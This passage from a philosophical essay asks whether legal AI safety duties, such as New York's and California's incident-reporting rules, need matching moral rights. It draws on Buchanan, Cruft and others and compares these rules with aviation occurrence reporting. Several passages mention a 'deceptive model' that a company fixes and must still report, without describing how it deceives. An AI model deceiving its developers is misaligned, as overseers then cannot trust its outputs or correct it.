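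The argument starts from what it takes for one person to have a moral right against another. If Ann has a right to repayment from Ben, he must owe the money to her. If he ought to pay her only because he promised his mother that he would clear his debts, he owes that duty to his mother. Buchanan thinks that to show the duty is owed to Ann, we must find something about Ann herself that is sufficient to ground it. He calls such duties "solely subject-grounded" in a passage reproduced by *18 Moral Duties are Subject-Grounded* (2020), a course blog on human rights.

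Cruft's *Human Rights as Rights* defines a closely related idea more exactly. A person's right is individualistically justified if and only if some feature of that person is important enough in itself to be a powerful ground for a right that protects or respects it, and nothing defeats that ground. An excessive burden on other people, for example, might defeat it.

With this in place, Buchanan's argument runs as follows:

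1. A moral right must be justified by what it does for the person who holds it.
2. Many legal human rights carry duties that require heavy public spending and limit the liberty of large numbers of people.
3. No single person's interests or freedom can justify duties of that size.
4. The justification for these legal rights must therefore include what they do for many other people.
5. So these legal rights can be justified even though no prior moral right matches them.

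His main example is vaccination. A government that takes the legal right to health seriously has to vaccinate enough people to reach herd immunity, the point at which outbreaks die out because too few people can still be infected. If one person with measles would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, then at least 14 people in every 15 must be immune, or about 93%. Reaching that level takes refrigerated vaccine, nurses, records and repeated follow-up with families who missed their appointments.

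A girl with leukaemia who can't be vaccinated has a very serious interest in not catching measles, and that interest would justify asking her classmates to stay at home when they are ill. But if she were the only person in the country whom measles could harm, a sensible government would look for a cheaper way to protect her than a national vaccination programme. Such a programme makes sense because it protects millions of people.

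Buchanan makes the same point about the legal right to democracy, which obliges governments to run fair elections nationwide. One voter's interest in voting could hardly justify providing all the polling stations. Cruft quotes him as saying that "you are not important enough to justify a set of duties" on the scale of human rights law.

The Mirroring View also allows for legal rights that merely serve moral ones, so a defender might say that herd immunity serves the girl's moral right not to be infected. But a private hospital built next to her house would serve that right too. A right can justify only those means of protecting it that are worth their cost, and her right alone doesn't make the national programme worth its cost.

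### Moral reasons without a matching right

The vaccination programme still has a strong moral justification because it stops children from dying. Buchanan requires a legal duty to have a moral justification of this kind, but not a matching moral right.

The political theorist Brooke Ackerly seemed to suggest that the human rights system needs no moral justification. Buchanan (2017), in *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, answers that people wield power through the system and that "the exercise of power always requires a justification." He adds that, in practice, officials have to interpret the law, resolve conflicts within it and set priorities, and they can't do this sensibly without some idea of its moral point. New York's officials will be in the same position when they decide which incident reports to follow up first.

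He is also less hostile to moral rights than his reputation might suggest. In the same reply he says he is still agnostic about whether the best justification of the whole system would include a short list of moral human rights or could rest on moral duties and basic values alone. The argument from cost doesn't settle the matter, because it shows that the right-holder's own moral right can't be the *whole* justification for an expensive duty, and Sangiovanni asks only that some moral right be an essential part of it.

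Rejecting that weaker claim requires a legal right that would be justified even if no moral right supported it. Buchanan and Sreenivasan, in *Taking international legality seriously*, offer the right not to be imprisoned for debt. They argue that a corresponding moral right is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify the legal one. One possible argument is that a man in a debtors' prison can't earn the money he owes, and taxpayers have to feed him. Those are decent reasons for a treaty to ban the practice, even if a man who gambled away his neighbour's savings has no moral right to stay out of jail. Sangiovanni could still ask whether the man's children have rights that the ban protects.

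When a legal rule seems to do more than its assumed purpose requires, Buchanan considers whether it has another purpose. He imagines a highly paid woman executive who earns somewhat less than men doing the same work. Her life is decent by any ordinary standard, so if human rights law existed only to secure decent lives, its ban on this sort of discrimination would be superfluous and therefore unjustified. He concludes that the law also serves to affirm everyone's equal basic status.

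Cruft thinks this conclusion is hasty. Some people recover from torture and live decent lives, but nobody infers that the ban on torture must have some purpose other than protecting wellbeing. Legal rights make a decent life more likely without guaranteeing it, and a ban on unequal pay can do this too.

Both points apply to the company that fixes a deceptive model the same afternoon and still has to report it. That report would look superfluous if the duty existed only to prevent injuries. On Buchanan's method, the report is unjustified unless the law has another purpose, such as informing the state about how these models fail. On Cruft's method, preventing injuries could be a sufficient purpose, because a general habit of reporting makes injuries less likely even if many individual reports prevent none.

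### A safety programme in invented numbers

Suppose a safety programme for AI models costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 300 million people by one in ten million. These numbers are invented. On average, the programme would prevent 30 deaths a year.

To compare deaths with dollars, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate partly from what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk. If ten million people would each pay $1 to remove a one-in-ten-million risk, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Using that figure:

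Value to one person: 1/10,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $1

Value to everyone: 300,000,000 × $1 = $300,000,000

The programme is worth six times what it costs. But if one resident had to justify it by what it does for her, she could point to $1 of benefit against $50 million of cost. Even if it saved her from certain death, this measure would put the benefit at only $10 million. (That last step stretches the measure, since it is meant for small risks to unidentified people, and rescuers will often spend far more on one person trapped in a mine.)

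The programme breaks even when it protects 50 million people, so it would be worth its cost in a country of 60 million but not in one of 40 million. Each resident would get the same $1 of protection in either country. The justification for the duty in the larger country must therefore depend at least partly on the other people who live there.

One could object that the resident has to justify only her share of the $50 million, which is about 17 cents. A claim worth $1 easily covers that. But 17 cents' worth of safety testing would protect nobody, so her claim can support the programme only in combination with millions of others, which is roughly what Buchanan says. A defender of moral rights might accept this and add that 300 million people each have a claim, and that the company must answer these claims together. That reply depends on the resident having a claim against the company to begin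 with. If the company were a bystander with money to spare, she probably wouldn't have one.

### Whether the argument has a real opponent

Some of Buchanan's critics complain that he is refuting a view nobody holds. Many rights in ordinary law match no prior moral right. In England, for example, someone selling a house may use the buyer's deposit towards another purchase before the sale is complete. Nobody had a moral right to do this before the rule existed, and the rule is justified because it helps people to buy and sell houses. James Griffin and Joseph Raz, two of the philosophers Buchanan has in mind, have denied that every justified legal human right needs a matching moral right, as has Tasioulas.

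Buchanan replies that philosophers assume the Mirroring View without arguing for it, because they use "human rights" for both moral and legal rights. He also says that virtually everything else important in the book would survive if his criticism of the view failed. In *Human Rights* (2016), his reply to another symposium, he declines to spend his life repairing the book.

The critics may well be right that nobody holds the Mirroring View. If so, everyone accepts that a legal right can be justified without a moral right of the same content, and the remaining dispute is about how often this happens and what justifies the legal right in those cases.

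Another criticism is that human rights law doesn't impose the enormous duties in Buchanan's second premise. Many of them come from United Nations committees, whose pronouncements don't bind states as a court's judgment does. The European Court of Human Rights, which does issue binding judgments, generally requires applicants to show that they have suffered some harm themselves. Nobody can use the court to demand that a state spend a certain amount on police training, but the family of a man whom state agents have probably kidnapped can demand a proper investigation, which the state plausibly owes to the man himself.

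This could be a serious problem for Buchanan's account of the treaties, but it doesn't help anyone looking for legal rights in the AI statutes that mirror moral rights. New York's reporting duty will be legally binding whether or not any resident can show that she was harmed.

A third criticism draws on Raz's point about ends and means. Someone who must get her daughter to school needn't drive her there, because they could take the bus or walk. Similarly, a state's duty to keep people safe doesn't require it to adopt any particular safety measure. Buchanan justifies some legal rights as means to ends such as health and physical security, so he seems to need to explain why the law should require those means.

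Buchanan can reasonably reply that a legislature needs good reasons to choose a law from among the acceptable ones, but doesn't need a moral duty to pass that exact law. The law's usefulness as a means to an important end can provide those reasons. Raz's point does mean that we can't infer from the usefulness of incident reports that developers already had a moral duty to file them. But Buchanan's argument doesn't depend on that inference, because the duty to file may have been added by the law.

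Buchanan proposes that new human rights treaties distinguish the rights they declare from administrative directives about how to realise them, since the directives should change with circumstances while the rights stay the same. New York's 72-hour deadline looks like such a directive.

### Cruft's two ways to save the Mirroring View

Cruft sees two ways to defend mirroring. The first is to find less demanding moral rights that support the legal ones. A person plausibly has a moral right that others not inflict disease on her, and a right to emergency medical help that isn't burdensome to give. Her own wellbeing is enough to ground both. A legal right to a vaccination programme could then "amplify" these rights, even though nobody had a moral right to the programme itself.

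Cruft admits that this view has a drawback. If the moral right is the core of a legal right and the rest is amplification, the rest seems less urgent. A government could then treat its duty not to infect people as essential and its duty to vaccinate them as optional, although failing to vaccinate might kill many more people.

It is also unclear how far a small right can be amplified. In the invented example, the resident's interest is worth $1 and the programme costs $50 million. If the benefits to everyone else make up the difference, Buchanan can say that those benefits justify the programme, however one describes its relation to her right.

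Still, Cruft thinks that giving up the Mirroring View would have a drawback too. He quotes the legal philosopher David Luban's joke that if people came to think of human rights as mere legal creations, nobody would found an organisation called Transnational Legal Claim Rights Watch to shame governments into respecting them.

Luban (2013), in *Human Rights Pragmatism and Human Dignity*, rejects the Mirroring View but argues that Buchanan's legal rights would fail without some connection to moral ones. Most international human rights are weakly enforced or not enforced at all. The United States, for instance, ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but declared that its articles create no claims in American courts, and it declined to let the treaty's committee hear complaints. A legal right can exist without a remedy, but a system made up mostly of such rights would hardly be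 a legal system. In practice the remedy is shame and bad publicity, which Luban thinks will work only if the rights matter to people morally.

His argument is about what makes legal duties effective, not what justifies them. It clearly applies to New York's smaller frontier developers, which face no civil penalty and so may have only public anger to fear. But people also get angry at companies that dodge their taxes, perhaps because those companies broke a fair rule that everyone else has to follow. If so, public shame can support a legal duty without any prior moral duty of the same kind.

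In his second defence, Cruft denies that a moral right must be justified by what it does for its holder. Raz gives the example of a journalist's right to keep her sources secret. The journalist has some interest in doing so, but hardly enough to justify letting her withhold evidence from a court. Her right is important because it serves the public, which learns things it otherwise wouldn't. If other moral rights are like this, Buchanan's first premise is false, and the benefits to millions of people could help justify each person's right.

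Cruft agrees that legal rights often work this way. Even the protections of criminal law, as legal rights, exist for citizens in general and not just for the particular citizen who relies on them. But he finds it hard to think of rights that exist prior to any law or institution and aren't grounded mainly in the person who holds them. For example, your interest in not being tortured is enough to give you a right not to be tortured, whether or not anyone else benefits. The journalist's right supports his doubt, since it depends on there being a press. He therefore concludes that Buchanan's argument still has force, which worries him.

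### Moral rights that begin with a law

Cruft corrects Buchanan on one point, because Buchanan sometimes writes as if a company or a state could owe someone a justified legal duty without owing it to her morally. Cruft's counterexample is graffiti on his barn. He thinks the law creates property rights over barns, yet someone who paints slogans on his barn wrongs him morally as well as legally. Once a legal right is justified, it helps settle what people morally owe its holder.

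Besson builds on this idea by claiming that the law can create moral rights, such as the right to take part in elections. She calls these rights conventional-moral because they exist only within a valuable social practice. Some, such as the right to property, need a practice but not necessarily a law. Conventional-moral rights protect a person's interest in the practice and in the collective goods it makes possible, so even a state's expensive duties can correspond to genuine moral rights.

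Besson also wants legal human rights to correspond to moral rights because courts reason about them in the same way that people reason about moral rights. Human rights courts regularly consider what a state owes a particular person and whether it had sufficient grounds for restricting that person's rights. If the legal rights generally had no moral counterpart, the courts would be making the same mistake all the time. Besson accepts that the law sometimes calls something a right when it isn't one, but thinks that this can't be true of human rights law in general.

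Even if Besson is correct, the new moral right can't be the legislature's reason for enacting the legal right, because the moral right didn't exist when the legislature voted. That reason must come from the interests and collective goods that the practice will serve. Buchanan could accept this and say that Besson has described what happens after a justified law comes into force.

Besson's argument also depends on the law giving rights to individuals, as human rights law does. New York's reporting duty has no obvious right-holder, so there may be no legal right for a moral right to arise alongside. The argument applies more clearly to safety employees in California, who can sue if their employer retaliates against them for disclosing a danger. This exact legal protection didn't exist before the statute. But once employees rely on it when deciding whether to speak up, a company that fires one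 of them for doing so seems to wrong her in the way Besson describes.

### Providing benefits and imposing risks

States provide vaccination programmes and elections, whereas an AI developer, like the neighbour with the bonfire, creates the danger. A person's claim that a laboratory must not leak measles into her street seems much stronger than a claim that her government must vaccinate the neighbours, because she is asking the laboratory to leave her alone rather than to help her.

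The distinction between the two also applies within vaccination. A familiar argument is that people who benefit from herd immunity should do their fair share to maintain it. *Reciprocity, Vulnerability, and the Moral Significance of Herd Immunity* rejects this argument because herd immunity mainly protects people who are not vaccinated. On its account, the duty to get vaccinated is a duty to protect vulnerable third parties. Protecting the girl with leukaemia may not be important enough to justify a national programme, but she might still have a claim on the boy at the next desk, who could give her measles.

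Creating a risk also changes which costs count as an excuse. A passer-by asked to spend $50 million on a stranger's safety can say that it is too much. A company can say this too, but it can also avoid the expense by not releasing the model. The $50 million is part of the cost of something the company has chosen to do.

Buchanan's due process example fits this case better than vaccination does. He says that the moral right to due process has a "much less demanding set of corresponding duties" than the legal right, because one individual's claim could not justify the full legal set. But the danger of a wrongful conviction comes from the state, which decides to prosecute. If the state told an accused woman that a proper trial was too expensive for just one defendant, she could sensibly reply that it should drop the charges. His argument looks weaker here than it does for vaccination, and a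 developer who says that testing is too expensive invites the same kind of reply.

The developer still owes people only reasonable care, not complete safety. But what counts as reasonable care depends partly on how many people are in danger.

A theatre owner owes every member of the audience a safe way out in a fire, and a large theatre needs more exits than a small one. It would be odd to deny a woman in the audience a right to a fire escape because protecting her life alone wouldn't justify the cost of the staircase. Her own life gives her the claim, and the presence of the rest of the audience means the owner can't object that the staircase costs too much. In terms of Cruft's definition, the other people might only prevent the cost from defeating her right, without being part of its ground.

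Buchanan could answer that the woman has only a general moral right to reasonable care, and that she alone still can't justify requiring eight staircases. But this answer concedes much to the defender of moral foundations, because it implies that the owner had a prior moral duty to build enough exits. A building code that requires eight may only make that duty more precise.

The $50 million safety programme can be described in the same way if the developer's own model creates the risk. The developer might already owe that much care to the 300 million people it endangers, and a law requiring the programme would then add little or nothing to its duty. If the state instead ordered the developer to spend $50 million on flood defences that saved the same number of lives, almost all of the duty would be new. Buchanan's argument from numbers therefore needs some account of who created the danger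 before it can show that an AI safety law goes beyond prior moral duties. He had less reason to separate the two cases because he was writing about the duties of states towards the people under their rule.

The argument is stronger for duties that are valuable because of what other people learn, such as the duty to report a fault that the company has already fixed. By filing the report, the company helps the state recognise patterns, much as a household does by filling in a census form. Suppose that preparing the report takes $20,000 of staff time, another invented figure. At $10 million per statistical life, one resident's interest would justify that cost only if the report lowered her risk of death by one in 500. A report about a repaired fault is unlikely to do that, so its justification has to come from many people's interests together.

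Catastrophic risks also support Buchanan's view. The programme could save an average of 30 lives a year by preventing either of two dangers. An AI model might cause small accidents across the country that together kill about 30 people a year, or it might cause no small accidents but carry a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing all 300 million people at once. Each resident's risk of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. Many people would still pay more to remove the second danger, because such a catastrophe would also end the country's institutions and leave nobody to have children or rebuild. If they are right, the additional reason can't come from any one resident's risk of death, since that risk is no higher. A legislature that requires developers to spend more on preventing a single great disaster than on preventing scattered accidents with the same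 expected toll therefore needs a justification beyond each resident's claim to her own safety.

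## The view that institutional practice supplies the justification

A football referee has to send the league the name of every player she cautions, because the league suspends players who collect too many cautions and can't do that without a record. It would be odd to justify her duty by a moral right that existed before football. On the practice-based view, many legal duties are likewise justified by their role in an institution and don't have to be derived from prior moral rights.

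The practice-based view is about what justifies a legal duty. It is easy to confuse with the claim that the practice of judges and officials makes a rule valid law, which is only about legal validity. The view also goes further than Buchanan's argument that a legal duty needs no matching moral right, because it adds that a legislature should look for the justification in institutional practice.

### What people use human rights for

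The view is best known from work on human rights. Its defenders start with what governments and international bodies do with human rights and work back to what the rights are. In Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), human rights mark the point at which one state may be justified in forcibly intervening in another. A government that respects them is safe from such intervention, however undemocratic it is. This role keeps the list short. Rawls included freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience and the security of ethnic groups from mass murder. He left out an equal right to vote, and few people think one country may invade another for failing to hold elections.

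The political theorist Charles Beitz took a wider view of the practice. Governments and campaigners also appeal to human rights when they give aid, criticise a state at the United Nations or help local activists. Beitz, in *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), therefore treats human rights as matters of international concern, of which armed intervention is only the extreme case. States have the first responsibility for protecting the people under their rule, and outsiders have a reason to act when a state fails. To justify adding a right to the list, someone has to show three things:

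- the right protects an interest so important that protecting it is a reasonable political priority;
- a state's laws and policies are a good way to protect that interest;
- a state's failure to protect it would be a suitable matter for international concern.

Beitz takes the last condition from how the international practice works. The first condition is a plain moral judgement about what matters to people, though not a claim that anyone already had a right.

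Raz agrees with Rawls that human rights limit a state's sovereignty, but in *Human rights without foundations* he criticises Rawls for confusing those limits with the limits of a state's legitimate authority. A mother who reads her teenage son's diary may exceed her authority as a parent, but this doesn't entitle the neighbours to take the diary away. Similarly, a government can do something it has no right to do without giving other governments a right to stop it. Whether they have that right depends partly on what they are like and whether they can be trusted to act fairly. Raz concludes that human rights depend on social conditions, including the nature of the international system, and can change as that system changes. He still asks which moral standards a right must meet to count as a human right, so he doesn't leave the whole question to international practice.

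Critics object that people have human rights because they are human, whatever the international system is like. The legal scholar Alain Zysset, who reviews the dispute in *Human Rights: Moral or Political?* (2019), thinks Raz's answer is empirical. Raz allows that some rights could belong to people simply as human beings, but he doubts that most of the rights now on official lists do. The objection has much less force against AI safety duties, because nobody thinks people have a duty to write to New York's Department of Financial Services simply because they are human.

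### Three steps for interpreting a practice

Sangiovanni, who defends the Grounding View of legal human rights, proposed a general version of this approach in a 2008 article, "Justice and the Priority of Politics to Morality". Levy (2007), in *Onto the reading list*, a blog post from when the article first appeared online, quotes its opening. There Sangiovanni grants that nobody disputes that institutions affect which policies best achieve justice, so the best policies for Corsica will differ from those for Poland. His more controversial claim is that existing institutions help to justify the principles of justice themselves, as well as the policies that carry them out.

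Jubb (2016), in *Recover it from the facts as we know them*, explains this with Sangiovanni's example of reciprocity, the principle that people should make a fair return for what they receive. A member of a football club who pays her subscription and attends training has probably done her share. A woman who offered to look after her sick brother on the same terms would have misunderstood what a family is. Reciprocity applies in both cases, but we can't tell what it requires until we know what kind of relationship is involved.

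The method has three stages, which Lægaard (2019), in *The Role of Interpretation of Existing Practice in Normative Political Argument*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Identify the practice. Decide which rules and activities belong to it, so that people who disagree about its meaning are at least discussing the same thing.
2. Interpret it. Find the point or purpose that makes the best sense of its parts taken together, and work out what reasons the participants could have for accepting its basic rules.
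3. Evaluate it. Ask what general values such as fairness require of a practice with that point, and criticise the rules that fall short.

The last stage relies on general moral values, so the method is compatible with Sangiovanni's belief that legal human rights need moral rights somewhere in their rationale. It is incompatible only with the claim that someone could derive the right rules from those values without first understanding the institution. Aquinas's builder also needs more than a general idea to build a house, but he chooses among acceptable designs. On Sangiovanni's view, the building's purpose would rule out many of the designs before anyone had to choose.

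### Occurrence reporting in aviation

Civil aviation is a good test of the method because its reporting rules are well established. EU Regulation No 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report events that endangered an aircraft, or could have done so if not dealt with. They have 72 hours from becoming aware of the event, and their employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the national authority. If there may be a safety risk, the employer must normally send its first findings within 30 days and its final ones within three months. Authorities pool the reports in a European database. An employer may not punish its staff for what they report, except in cases such as deliberate misconduct.

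The regulation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An interpreter shouldn't accept this just because it is written down, but the rules support it. Officials who mainly wanted to assign blame wouldn't protect a pilot who admits a mistake, and would have little interest in a loose panel that a mechanic noticed before take-off.

The crash of TWA Flight 514 illustrates why people in aviation care so much about events in which nobody was hurt. On 1 December 1974, the plane hit a hillside in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood how soon they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system open to the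 whole industry.

If the point of reporting is to learn from one flight how to make the next one safer, several duties follow. A pilot who descends too early, notices and climbs again should report it, even though she has harmed nobody and her passengers no longer need a warning, because another crew might not notice in time. Her employer should not punish her for an honest report, or the next pilot will keep quiet. The authority should send what it learns to other airlines, since otherwise the reports would do no good. We can derive these duties without deciding whether the pilot owed anyone a report before the system existed.

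The same reasoning explains why an AI company should report a deceptive model even if it repairs the model the same afternoon and thinks reporting would be pointless. The repair protects people from that model, but engineers elsewhere may be about to train another one with the same fault. That risk justifies the duty to report more directly than trying to find someone the company still needs to warn.

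It also gives us grounds for criticising the AI laws. If they serve the same purpose as aviation reporting, they leave out most of the useful events. Apart from the clause on deceptive models, the state laws count an event as a critical safety incident only if harm has already happened, which is a little like asking airlines to report only crashes. California's planned annual, anonymised summary would also be a slow way to warn other developers. If TWA could have learned of United's narrow escape only through a similar summary, the warning could easily have arrived after the crash.

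But the AI laws may have a different purpose. Their 24-hour rule for imminent danger looks like a way to summon help. Ziosi's account of the California law emphasises evidence for future policy, for which a yearly summary is adequate. Someone who thought the main purpose was to hold companies to account would find it strange that the reports are confidential. Until somebody settles what the laws are for, a defender of the practice-based view can't tell which duties serve the practice.

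### Whether AI has a practice to interpret

The question is hard to settle partly because the practice has barely begun. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force so far, and legislatures have not agreed on a single definition of a safety incident. For now, an interpreter has mainly the statutes to work from. In a few years there will also be reports, decisions by officials about which reports to pursue, perhaps some court cases, and engineers who have grown used to the rules.

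A statute does not by itself establish a practice. Zysset makes a similar point about human rights when he says that a treaty on its own can remain "totally inert". He complains that philosophers keep professing respect for human rights practice without doing the empirical work of finding out what it is, or whether there is "a recognizable practice at all". This complaint, if fair, is more serious for AI safety duties, because the law behind them is much newer. Even in 2009, sixty-one years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Beitz headed a section of his book on human rights "An emergent practice".

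Even an old set of rules may have no single purpose for an interpreter to find, because nobody gave it one. Lægaard tests Sangiovanni's method on how Denmark regulates religion. The Danish constitution says that statutes will lay down rules for the established church and for other religious communities, but parliament never passed a systematic set. It passed separate laws on matters such as parish elections and tax exemptions. Meanwhile, officials gradually developed the criteria for approving other religious communities, and a panel of experts later put those criteria in order.

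Lægaard concludes that Sangiovanni's thesis has serious problems, although many of the ideas behind it survive in the more familiar method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. *Human rights practices*, an article about Beitz's book, instead proposes accepting that human rights involve several distinct practices and designing a theory that is true to each. AI safety reporting could be several practices too. A 24-hour call to the emergency services and a yearly statistical summary may need separate justifications, even though the same statute provides for both.

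This view has the same timing problem as Besson's idea that law can create moral rights. The role of reports in an AI safety system can justify keeping or improving the duty once the system is running, but it couldn't have been New York's original reason for setting one up. A defender could reply that the legislature was extending an older and broader practice, in which people who run dangerous industries tell the state what goes wrong. That seems a reasonable description of what happened.

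The justification then depends on how much AI development resembles those industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement about this. Some people think regulators could apply the controls from other safety-critical industries to frontier AI with only minor changes. Others, including Kierans and colleagues, would choose different tools for different kinds of harm.

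Aviation's rules on documenting and checking software seem fairly easy to copy, but its confidentiality rules may be harder. Because there are hundreds of airlines, a report with the names removed reveals little about who sent it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a well-informed reader could often guess which of them an anonymous summary was about. The same confidentiality rules might therefore encourage less frankness in AI than they do in aviation.

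### When a practice is too lax

Even if AI develops a settled practice, that practice may be a bad one. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on how Japan governed nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Juraku and Sugawara found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath the formal compliance procedures. Everybody had a role and followed the procedures, but serious safety problems went unaddressed. If a duty's justification comes from its role in an institution, it seems that a philosopher could describe the roles in this institution, find them consistent and approve of it.

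Jubb worries more generally that a theorist who starts by interpreting a practice may fit her principles to the facts when she should demand that people change those facts.

American courts met a version of this problem in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Learned Hand, who later proposed the test of carelessness described above, wrote the appeal court's opinion in 1932. He held that the tugs were unseaworthy without a receiver, which cost little and gave great protection. He said that the law requires ordinary prudence in most cases, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must decide in the end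 what care requires.

Kierans and colleagues describe going without a radio as common practice at the time, but the facts were less clear. The trial judge had found that almost all coastal tugs carried one, while Hand thought there was no settled custom either way, so he didn't strictly need to overrule a custom to decide the case. His principle still became part of American negligence law. Kierans and colleagues conclude from it that a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework published by the US standards agency NIST, could influence a court's view of what is reasonable even if most developers ignore it.

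The case counts against the view that what an industry usually does settles what it ought to do, but a defender of the practice-based view need not hold that. The purpose of towing is to get the cargo to port, so a tug owner who saves a few dollars on a radio and loses the barges has failed by the standards of his own trade. Negligence law is also a practice, and its purpose is not to let each industry set its own rules. Similarly, if AI developers all reported as little as possible, someone could criticise them because their reports no longer helped anyone to prevent accidents.

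A practice-based theorist can criticise a practice in other ways. In Jubb's example, critics could demand the abolition of United States laws that contained racial hierarchies because those laws conflicted with the country's official egalitarianism. Sangiovanni also sets a minimum standard, under which an institution can't be just, whatever its point, if it depends on systematic coercion and nobody could justify its terms to the people under it. *Out of Practice* (2024) questions whether the usual versions of the view can explain how we are able to criticise our practices. It proposes that justice is one of the purposes of politics, as beauty is a purpose of art.

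These replies deal well with a good institution that has become lax, but less well with one whose purpose is bad. The members of a price-fixing ring have duties that serve its clear purpose, and they can complain without inconsistency when one of them secretly cuts his prices. But no one would say that the ring's purpose justifies those duties. Somebody has to judge that a practice's purpose is worth serving before that purpose can justify anything. Sangiovanni's minimum standard and Beitz's condition that a right protect an important interest are both judgements of that kind.

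Identifying the point of a practice often requires a similar judgement. Jubb, who broadly defends the method, warns that its supporters have paid too little attention to rival interpretations of the practices they discuss. An AI executive might sincerely think that safety reporting exists to reassure the public, while a state official might think it exists to find dangerous faults. Much of the present legislation fits either interpretation. The official's is better, but mainly because finding dangerous faults saves lives, while reassuring people who are still in danger does not.

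On the practice-based view, safety law therefore still depends on a moral judgement about what is worth protecting, but not on one about what developers already owed. A person can think it important for pilots and AI companies to learn from one another's mistakes without believing that any of them had a moral duty to report those mistakes before a reporting system existed.

### Luban's argument from shame

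Luban agrees with Beitz that philosophers should take their theory of human rights from human rights practice, but he thinks the practice would fail if people stopped caring morally about those rights. He argues against Buchanan that international institutions have little power to enforce human rights, and that a system full of rights without remedies would hardly be a legal system. Shame therefore has to serve as the remedy, he argues, and it works only if people see a connection between the legal rights and moral ones. He illustrates the last point with regulations on the size of shipping cartons. Breaching them would not embarrass a head of state, and nobody would risk her life to protest against it.

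Luban's best evidence for the power of shame comes from war. The US government argued for years that human rights law did not apply to its drone strikes. Then, in May 2013, it announced that it would prefer capturing suspects to killing them and would strike only when nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt. A former Pentagon official also said that, early in the Iraq war, a strike likely to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the president or the defence secretary. Luban heard officers say that the number later fell to ten, and it eventually came close to zero. The laws of war set no such threshold, because they compare civilian deaths with the military value of the target. Luban thinks the government feared public outrage.

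This is plausible, but the only alternative he considers is that officials feared prosecution, which he rightly rejects. Commanders may also have learned that killing civilians helped their enemies recruit. If outrage was the cause, it made the government stricter than the law required, so the example shows that moral feelings can strongly influence conduct without closely following the legal rule.

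The moral connection Luban has in mind is also weaker than it first sounds. He considers human dignity a "virtual" foundation, like the painted rock beneath a painted tower in an image he borrows from Wittgenstein. The rock doesn't hold the tower up, since both are only paint, but without it the tower would appear to float. People in the human rights movement need to share the conviction that every individual counts and that nobody should have to beg for her rights, but they don't need a philosophical proof that dignity gives everyone these rights.

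The last step of his argument therefore depends on what people believe. Luban says that we tie these rights to something basic about humanity "rightly or wrongly". A false belief could produce just as much shame as a true one. People have felt deeply ashamed of having a child outside marriage, but their shame was never good evidence of a moral duty not to have one. His argument could fully explain why states comply and still leave open whether the legal rights need a moral right to justify them.

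The first two steps do not apply to the AI statutes. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that hides an incident, in ordinary courts whose judgments companies generally obey. The penalty may be too small, but in a working legal system that doesn't put the duty's legal status in doubt. The claim about motives may still apply, because a company that isn't worried by the penalty needs another reason to report an incident.

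### Small fines, a dropped pledge and a voluntary accord

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, whom Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The most that SB 53 allows a court to impose for one violation is $1 million:

$1,000,000 / $20,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A hundred violations, each with the maximum penalty, would cost it only 0.5% of a year's revenue. If reporting an incident would delay an important product by a week, the fine gives the company almost no financial reason to report.

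A company might report for reasons other than shame. It might fear that legislators will pass a harsher law, or its lawyers might routinely tell it to obey statutes. Shame is also a weaker motive here because developers file their reports in confidence, so the public will not usually know when one is missing and cannot be outraged by it. Employees would know, so California's protection for those who speak up may do more to make shame effective than any increase in the fine.

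Voluntary pledges are a better test of shame because no fine backs them. Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presumably had more to lose from bad publicity than most of its rivals, because it has made safety a large part of its public image, but the prospect of criticism wasn't enough to preserve the pledge.

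This is only one case, and Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than secretly breaking it. Concern for its reputation may well explain that openness. A statute would not necessarily have prevented the change. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but they may amend a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The case is good evidence that competition can lead a company to go back on a public promise. It is not evidence either way on whether Anthropic ought to have kept the promise, or whether a law requiring such pauses would be good.

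Poor compliance can affect a duty's justification when that justification depends on the duty's results. If every developer ignored the reporting rule, the state would learn nothing from it, and a justification based on learning from incidents would fail. But that might be a reason to raise the fine rather than repeal the rule. And a rule that everybody obeyed could still be unjustified, such as a price-fixing agreement that all its members follow.

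President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is voluntary, so it imposes no legal duty. It is too recent for anyone to know whether the companies will comply.

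Trump may be right that the agreement binds its six signatories. People ought to keep their promises, and perhaps companies should too, though a president can't make an agreement morally binding by saying it is. Suppose Congress later turned the same terms into a statute covering every frontier developer. The signatories would already have had a moral duty to comply because they had promised. A developer that had refused to sign would not, though it might have owed people some of the same precautions for other reasons. Yet Congress would presumably have the same reasons to require audits of both, and it would be strange if a company could weaken the case for auditing it by refusing to promise.

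## The view that law alone creates the duty, and whether that duty must be obeyed

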